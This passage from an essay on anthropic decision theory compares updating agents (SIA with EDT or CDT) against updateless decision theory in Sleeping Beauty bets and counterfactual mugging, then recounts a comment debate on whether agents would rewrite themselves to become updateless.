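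If Omega instead predicts by reading the agent's diary, an agent that updates will pay only if it believes that it may be part of Omega's thinking about the diary. This belief need not correspond to anything in the world, and the main reason to hold it is that it leads the agent to pay. UDT pays simply because the prediction depends on the agent's policy. So counterfactual mugging without a simulation still favours UDT, at least for anyone who thinks the agent should pay. Neither the bets on Sleeping Beauty nor the separate bets on the size of the universe in the presumptuous philosopher case favour UDT over a thirder who uses CDT.

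### In defence of betting at 4/5

All of this assumes that an agent should do what it would have planned beforehand. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects this assumption and defends even the combination that leads an agent to pay 80 cents for Beauty's ticket.

The essay's reply to the Dutch book depends on which options Beauty has. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she commits to accepting only the Sunday bet, because she has nothing to update on yet and can see that the two bets together lose money. If she can't commit, then on waking she faces a choice about the second bet alone. She believes that tails is more likely than heads and that accepting now means accepting at both tails wakings, so she accepts. The two bets together guarantee a loss, but she never had the option of choosing them as a pair. According to the essay, she has no reason to weigh the coin's other result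 as she would have on Sunday, since the world in which it happened doesn't exist.

Someone who can't commit herself on Sunday can still wish she could. The bets she will accept on waking lose her $20 on heads and win her $10 on tails, an expected loss of $5, so on Sunday she would pay almost $5 for a pill that made her refuse them. But the women Armstrong's machine creates have no earlier time at which to make a plan, so it is harder to say whose plan their choices go against.

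One might answer that such women would lose money in the long run. But the loss depends on how many experiments there are. Suppose the researchers run N experiments in the same world, each with its own coin, and that Beauty uses SIA and EDT, cares about the winnings in all of them, and expects the same choice at every waking. The most she will pay for a ticket is then

(6N + 2) / (9N + 1).

This is 0.80 for one experiment, 0.74 for two and 0.668 for a hundred, approaching 2/3 as the number grows. With many coins, the total number of wakings hardly varies between possible worlds, so SIA has little effect on her beliefs and the double counting disappears. An updater who cares about everyone in a long series of experiments therefore bets almost exactly as UDT would. The two disagree most about experiments that happen only once, for which there are no long-run results to show which is right.

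The essay's complaint about fitting beliefs to decisions also applies to the matching results. If EDT agents should be halfers and CDT agents should be thirders, someone unsure which decision theory is right has to adjust her credence in a coin toss to reflect that uncertainty, and the adjustment is different if she is selfish.

In one of the essay's examples, ten people are in a room, and God puts a red jacket on one of them at random if a coin lands heads, or on all ten if it lands tails. Everyone in a red jacket can accept a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone who cares only about her own money, and who doesn't treat her jacket as evidence, values the bet at 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = 50 cents. But before she knew what she would be wearing, a plan to accept was worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $2 − 0.5 × $1, a loss of 40 cents. If she updates, she gives heads a probability of 1/11 and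 refuses. Staying at 1/2 was supposed to keep EDT agents in line with their plans, but here it makes her accept a bet she would have planned to refuse.

One reader agreed that fitting beliefs to a decision theory is bizarre, but took this as a sign that one of the essay's assumptions was wrong, not as support for updating with EDT. The reader has a point, because the essay's argument gives a reason not to judge SIA and EDT together but doesn't show that either is correct.

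The author offers a separate argument for the belief rules. The probability that you exist with your present evidence in a given world is the probability that you exist there at all, multiplied by the fraction of its observers who have that evidence. If you were certain to exist in any world with suitable conditions, only the fraction matters, and the result is SSA with all observers in the reference class. If your chance of existing is proportional to the number of observers, that number cancels the fraction's denominator, and the result is SIA. This argument doesn't involve bets, but it depends on the obscure question of how likely you were to exist. Schwarz (2025) looks for another standard that doesn't involve betting. He treats Beauty's amnesia as a limitation she must compensate for, and asks which way of updating gives her new beliefs the greatest expected accuracy.

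### Agents that would rewrite themselves

In the comments on the essay, Dai answered that updating agents would make their future selves updateless. Suppose you expect your future self to update, or to care only about itself, in ways that go against what you want now. You could commit it to a particular policy, but it may have more computing power than you and be better able to work out which policy is best. So it is better to make it updateless and leave the calculation to it. If most agents are in this position, most agents who ever exist will be updateless. Dai thought it would be strange if updating were correct in some sense and almost nobody did it.

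The author agreed that such an agent should rewrite itself, but only to be updateless from that moment on. It would keep what it had already learned, including anything it had concluded by SIA. He answered the argument from numbers by saying that most later agents would be updateless because a predecessor had bound them, whereas nobody had bound him. This is a good reply, since earlier agents can make a practice common by imposing it. But it does not refute Dai's practical point. An updater who can rewrite herself will stop updating on whatever she learns next, even if she is right to have updated until then.

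Dai doubted that there is anything special about the prior an agent has when it rewrites itself. You could resolve today that, if you ever conclude that updatelessness is correct, you will adopt today's prior instead of the one you have then. When you reach that conclusion, you could also reason that your 15-year-old self would have made the same resolution if he had known about the idea, and that his failure to do so was a historical accident you can now correct.

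Dai wrote in the same comment that a fixed decision theory would settle which prior to use, but that people don't follow one. They act on ideas, which can change. He didn't know whether philosophers would eventually tell him to become updateless, or which prior they would tell him to use.

The author answered that he saw no mistake to correct from his present point of view. Another reader asked whether anyone would want his ten-year-old self to be able to lock him in forever.
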